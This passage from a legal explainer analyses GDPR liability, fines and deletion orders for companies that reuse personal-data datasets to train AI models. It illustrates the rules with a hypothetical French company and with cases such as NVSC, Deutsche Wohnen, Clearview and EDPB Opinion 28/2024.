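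Causation is often the hardest thing to prove for someone whose data is in a training set. The company's training did not cause the man to lose his job if his employer found the photo on the university's download page. He has a much better case against the company if the employer found it in the cleaned dataset that the company published.

### Who has to pay

Every controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage that the processing causes. A processor is liable only if it breaches a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acts outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. If the company had no legal basis for using the photos and the labelling firm only tagged them as its contract required, people can normally claim from the company but not from the firm.

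Under Article 82(3), a controller or processor avoids liability if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The Court reads this defence narrowly. A controller cannot rely on it merely because hackers took the data (C-340/21) or because an employee ignored instructions (C-741/21). A reuser has a better chance if it can show that the harm came entirely from someone else's processing, such as the university's publication of the data.

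Where several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, Article 82(4) makes each of them liable for all of it. Whoever pays in full can then recover the others' shares under Article 82(5).

The French company and a scraping firm plan a new photo dataset together and publish it with captions that reveal people's illnesses. A court awards €500 each to 300 people, or €150,000 in total. It finds the scraper 60 per cent responsible and the company 40 per cent. The scraper then becomes insolvent, and its creditors receive 10 per cent of what it owes them.

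The shares do not affect the 300 people's claims, so they collect the whole €150,000 from the company. The company claims the scraper's €90,000 share in the insolvency and gets €9,000. It therefore pays €141,000 in total, although its own 40 per cent share was €60,000. If the company had become insolvent instead, the scraper would have paid €144,000.

The result changes if the scraper and the company were separate controllers. Suppose the scraper published the dataset for its own reasons, and the company later downloaded it and published its own version. The court finds that the scraper's publication caused €300 of each person's damage and the company's caused €200.

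| With the scraper insolvent | Joint controllers | Separate controllers |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays the 300 people | €150,000 | €60,000 |
| The scraper's estate pays the 300 people | Nothing | €9,000 |
| The company recovers from the estate | €9,000 | Nothing |
| The company's final cost | €141,000 | €60,000 |
| Each person receives | €500 | €230 |

The finding on roles therefore costs the company €81,000. If a joint controller becomes insolvent, the other joint controllers bear the loss, whereas if the controllers are separate, the people harmed bear it. An indemnity clause is worth little against an insolvent partner, so a company joining a project as a joint controller should consider asking for proof of insurance or a guarantee.

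Real harm may be harder to divide if both publications contributed to one lost job. The man could argue that the two controllers were involved in the same processing, or that national law makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss. Recital 146 allows a court to apportion compensation among defendants in the same proceedings if national law permits it and the person harmed still receives full compensation.

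### The two tiers of fines

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. For a company, each is a fixed amount or a percentage of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| | Lower tier, Article 83(4) | Higher tier, Article 83(5) and (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | €10 million or 2 per cent | €20 million or 4 per cent |
| With a turnover of €800 million | €16 million | €32 million |
| Breaches by a reuser | No data protection impact assessment, Article 28 contract, Article 26 arrangement or record of processing; poor security; failure to report a data breach | No legal basis; no exception for sensitive data; more data than necessary; no notice; unanswered requests; unlawful transfers outside the EU; disobeying a regulator's order |

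The percentages set the maximum fine once turnover exceeds €500 million, and the fixed amounts apply below that. If a company breaks several rules in the same or linked operations, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. A company with a turnover of €800 million that had neither a legal basis nor an impact assessment for the same training would therefore risk up to €32 million, not the combined €48 million.

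Turnover means the turnover of the whole economic unit, which can include a parent company and its other subsidiaries. An AI start-up with sales of €5 million faces the same maximum fine as the €800 million group it belongs to. Each member state decides whether and how far regulators may fine public bodies, so the university might face no fine for a breach that would cost a company millions.

Most fines are far below the maximum. Regulators must consider factors such as the seriousness and length of the breach, the number of people affected, the kind of data, earlier breaches, cooperation and any financial gain. But the mistakes a reuser is most likely to make with a dataset mostly fall in the higher tier of fines. According to CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), a missing legal basis and breaches of the general data protection principles remain the most frequent reasons for significant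 fines.

### A fine needs intent or negligence

On 5 December 2023 the Court of Justice decided two cases on whether regulators can fine an organisation that was not at fault. In *NVSC*, the Lithuanian case about the COVID-19 app, Lithuania and the Council of the EU argued that member states could allow such fines. The CJEU (2023) rejected this because the GDPR alone sets the substantive conditions for fines, and different national conditions could distort competition between companies. To impose a fine, a regulator must establish that the controller committed the breach intentionally or negligently.

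That protection is limited, because a regulator can fine a controller that "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the GDPR. A developer that trained on a dataset widely reported as stolen could not avoid a fine by saying that it did not know what Article 6 requires.

The other case concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that kept tenants' data in an archive. According to the CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), Berlin's regulator found that the company had intentionally failed to make regular erasure possible between May 2018 and March 2019. The regulator fined the company €14,385,000 and added 15 smaller fines for unnecessarily storing particular tenants' data. A Berlin court ended the proceedings because, as it read German law, only a natural person could commit the offence, and the authorities first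 had to attribute it to a company representative.

The Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a company directly, without identifying the person responsible. The company is liable for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, and under the *NVSC* judgment this holds even if its management did not know. If a junior engineer at the French company trains on portraits that the company had decided to exclude, the directors' ignorance does not by itself prevent a fine.

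The fault requirement has since led a court to annul one of the largest GDPR fines. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its online behavioural advertising (Reuters, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, 2026). On 12 March 2026 the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine because the CNPD had not analysed whether Amazon was negligent. The CNPD (2026) stresses that the court still agreed that Amazon had breached the GDPR, because legitimate interest did not justify its processing and its information to users fell short. The court no longer had to rule on the CNPD's order to correct Amazon's practices because Amazon had already complied.

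The Amazon case shows why a reuser should not treat the fault rule as permission to take risks with unsettled law. An organisation that misjudges a difficult balancing test in good faith may avoid a fine, but it may still have to stop the processing. Dated records of its source checks and legal assessment are its best evidence that it was not negligent.

### When a controller answers for its processor

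A regulator can fine a controller for what a processor did on its behalf. If the labelling firm leaves the French company's photos on an open server while tagging them, both the firm and the company risk a fine. Since the *NVSC* judgment allows a controller to be fined only if it was at fault, a regulator would presumably examine how the company chose, instructed and supervised the firm.

The controller is not liable for its processor's actions if the processor used the data for its own purposes, processed it in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or did something that nobody could reasonably think the controller had agreed to. The processor then counts as the controller of that processing, and any fine should go to the processor. This would apply to the labelling firm if it trained its own tagging model on the portraits. The original controller still needs evidence that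 it had not agreed to the extra use, such as a contract that forbids it.

### Orders to delete a dataset or a model

For a developer, an order under Article 58 can be worse than a fine. A regulator can issue a warning or a reprimand, or require the controller to answer a data subject's request or make its processing lawful. It can also restrict or ban processing, stop transfers outside the EU, and order the controller to erase data. The French company could pay a fine and continue its lawful work, but a ban on using the 2 million photos could end its project immediately.

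In March 2024 the Court of Justice held in *Újpesti Polgármesteri Hivatal* (C-46/23) that a regulator can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody in the dataset has requested it. The ruling also covers data that the controller obtained from another source. A regulator could therefore order the company to delete its copy despite the university's part in the collection.

According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), a regulator could order an AI developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model trained on it, or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

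By this reasoning, good records can help a company avoid an order to delete its model. Suppose 400 of the photos came from a hacked album. If the company can identify them, it can delete them and repeat its two-day fine-tuning. If it has thrown away the source information, it cannot separate the 400 from the rest, and a regulator has a stronger reason to order the deletion of the whole dataset and the model.

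The Court held in *Land Hessen* (C-768/21) that a regulator does not have to take corrective action after a breach if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate, for example because the controller has already taken steps to end the breach and prevent a repeat. A company that discovers a problem therefore has a good reason to fix it before a regulator intervenes.

### Three scenarios for models trained on unlawful data

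The EDPB's opinion also considers whether training a model without a legal basis affects whether the model can lawfully be used later. It does not address other breaches, such as a missing notice, and distinguishes three scenarios.

**When the same controller develops and uses a model that still contains personal data**, it must stop processing that data in the model if a regulator orders the data deleted. Without such an order, the effect of the earlier breach on later use depends on the circumstances, including whether development and use have separate purposes. A controller that relies on legitimate interest for using the model must consider the breach in the balancing test. If the French company had trained on portraits without a legal basis, its assessment for the app would have to take that into account.

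**A different controller uses the model, which still contains personal data.** Regulators assess the developer and the new controller separately, because each must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. The new controller has to carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB expects it to consider:

- where the training data came from;
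- whether the data came from a personal data breach;
- whether a regulator or court has found that the developer's processing infringed the GDPR.

The greater the risks to the people whose data went into the model, the more thorough the check must be. A restaurant that uses a language model to write menus should not need to investigate as thoroughly as a hospital that adopts a model trained on patient records. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems that process personal data must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. Regulators can take this declaration into account, but the EDPB does not accept it as conclusive proof of compliance.

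If the new controller relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach again counts in the balancing test, and a more serious breach weighs more heavily. Filters that prevent users from extracting personal data reduce the risk, particularly if the new controller cannot switch them off.

**The developer anonymises the model before it is used.** If the controller can demonstrate, rather than merely claim, that using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and unlawful processing during training should not affect it. If users later enter personal data, the GDPR applies to that data, but the unlawful training should not make its processing unlawful. Regulators can still take action over the original training.

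The French company fine-tuned a model that another organisation developed, so it is in the position of a different controller and should check how the original developer trained the model. The opinion does not directly address someone who takes over a dataset, but the same approach suits that case. The CNIL's test for manifestly unlawful datasets also depends on what the reuser cannot ignore.

### Should the unlawfulness pass to the next user?

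Article 2-decies of Italy's Data Protection Code forbids anyone to use personal data that was processed unlawfully, even by somebody else. The EDPB's opinion mentions it in a footnote as a national rule that regulators may have to consider. One argument for such a strict rule is that selling unlawfully obtained data does not reduce the harm to the people it describes. Another is that if a sale made the data lawful to use, a developer could leave the unlawful scraping to a small firm with no assets and buy the result.

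A developer that has another company scrape personal data is already a controller of the scraping, and directly responsible for it, if it ordered the collection and chose the sources. A strict rule that makes reuse unlawful after any earlier GDPR breach would therefore mainly affect buyers who had no part in the collection, and for them it goes too far. It would bar everyone from using a dataset because its first publisher forgot to name a recipient in a privacy notice. A reuser would also have to prove that every earlier controller had complied with the whole GDPR, which hardly anyone could do for a dataset that has changed hands several times.

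The EDPB's approach is fairer because it considers how serious the breach was and what the next user knew or should have found out. Suppose the French company checks the university's dataset properly in March, finds nothing wrong, and trains on it in the summer. In October a regulator rules that the university had no legal basis for publishing the photos. A regulator would struggle to call the summer training negligent, but after the ruling the company must repeat its balancing test and may have to delete the photos. The regulator can also order the deletion if the company's use is unlawful, even if nobody was at fault.

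A test based on knowledge could reward developers who avoid asking questions. The duty to assess the data's source is meant to prevent this, since a company that never did so cannot show that it complied. The safeguards are weaker when the model is anonymous. A developer could scrape data unlawfully, train a model that retains nothing about anyone, delete the evidence and keep a valuable product. The EDPB says regulators can still sanction the training. A fine can take the profit into account, but it is less clear that a regulator could order the model's deletion, because Article 58(2)(g) covers the erasure of personal data and an anonymous model contains none.

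### Action against those who use somebody else's data

Clearview AI, an American company, scraped photos of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. In its European cases, Clearview as the supplier and a customer were each held liable for their own breaches.

The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in a decision of 16 May 2024. According to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, the company had no legal basis for its database, processed biometric data unlawfully, failed to inform people and did not answer two access requests. The regulator also issued four orders to end the violations, with penalties of up to €5 million for disobeying them, according to Euronews (2024). The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could also expect "hefty fines".

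Sweden's regulator, IMY, had already fined a Clearview user in February 2021. The national police authority was fined SEK 2.5 million, about €250,000, because a few employees had used Clearview without authorisation. According to IMY's *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*, the police had processed biometric data unlawfully, lacked adequate organisational measures and had not carried out an impact assessment. IMY also ordered the police to train their staff, inform the people whose data they had sent to Clearview where confidentiality rules allowed it, and ensure as far as possible that this data was erased.

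The Swedish decision is only partly relevant to AI developers. It applied the Criminal Data Act, Sweden's law on police data, rather than the GDPR, and the police had used a finished search service without training anything. But the regulator penalised the police for their own use of the tool, regardless of who had built the database. The French fine on Solocal, which had bought marketing data without valid proof of consent, follows the same principle under the GDPR.

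Decisions about reused training data are very rare. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes Italy's fine on OpenAI, which a Rome court annulled in March 2026, as the only final decision on the public launch of generative AI. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also began examining ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision on that period. OpenAI's move to an Irish headquarters may have stalled some of those cases.

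More recent fines on AI companies concern other problems. Italy fined the developer of a virtual companion €5 million for several breaches, including poor age checks, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*. In July 2026, Italy also fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000. Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) lists breaches including deficient notices and a late impact assessment, but none involving a reused dataset.

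Regulators have achieved more by pressing companies to change their plans. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its AI training in June 2024, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and output filters. In August 2024 the same regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to a permanent suspension. In November 2026 X also suspended training on information its AI agent had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

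A large fine can take years to collect. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the fines imposed by Ireland's regulator at about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million. A court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable. An urgent order to stop training may therefore be a more immediate threat to a developer with a product to launch.

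Regulators have issued few decisions on reused datasets, so reusers have little guidance on how regulators would calculate a fine or when they would order a model deleted. This does not show that regulators approve of reused datasets, because most people in such datasets do not know about them and so do not complain, and some companies changed their practices before a regulator reached a formal decision.

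### How unclear roles make matters worse

Suppose the French company sends its photos to the original model developer's fine-tuning service, and the two never agree on their roles. The company assumes the developer is responsible because it does the training, while the developer assumes it is only a processor. Neither tells the people in the photos about the developer or carries out an impact assessment. A woman who discovers the project asks the developer to delete her portrait. The developer does not forward her request to the company, and the one-month deadline passes. Later, the model reveals her illness to other users.

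The confusion has led to several avoidable breaches. The missing notice and the unanswered request fall under the higher tier of fines. The missing impact assessment and the missing Article 28 contract or Article 26 arrangement, whichever the parties needed, fall under the lower tier. If a court finds that the parties decided together how and why to fine-tune the model, the woman can claim full compensation from either of them, so the developer might have to pay for harm from a project it thought belonged entirely to its customer.

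Similarly, in *NVSC*, the health centre and the app company each blamed the other, and the regulator fined both as joint controllers. It found that the centre had failed, among other things, to inform people, secure their data and carry out an impact assessment. The fines were small, but the dispute over who was responsible reached the EU's highest court.

A wrong label in a contract does not by itself create liability for damage. If the company called the developer a "processor" but somebody still informed people, answered their requests and secured the photos, there may be little for anyone to claim. The Court of Justice also held in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-60/22) that a missing Article 26 arrangement or record of processing does not make the processing unlawful in the sense that gives people a right to erasure. A regulator can still penalise the parties for the missing document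 or order them to supply it, but they do not have to delete the dataset for that reason alone.
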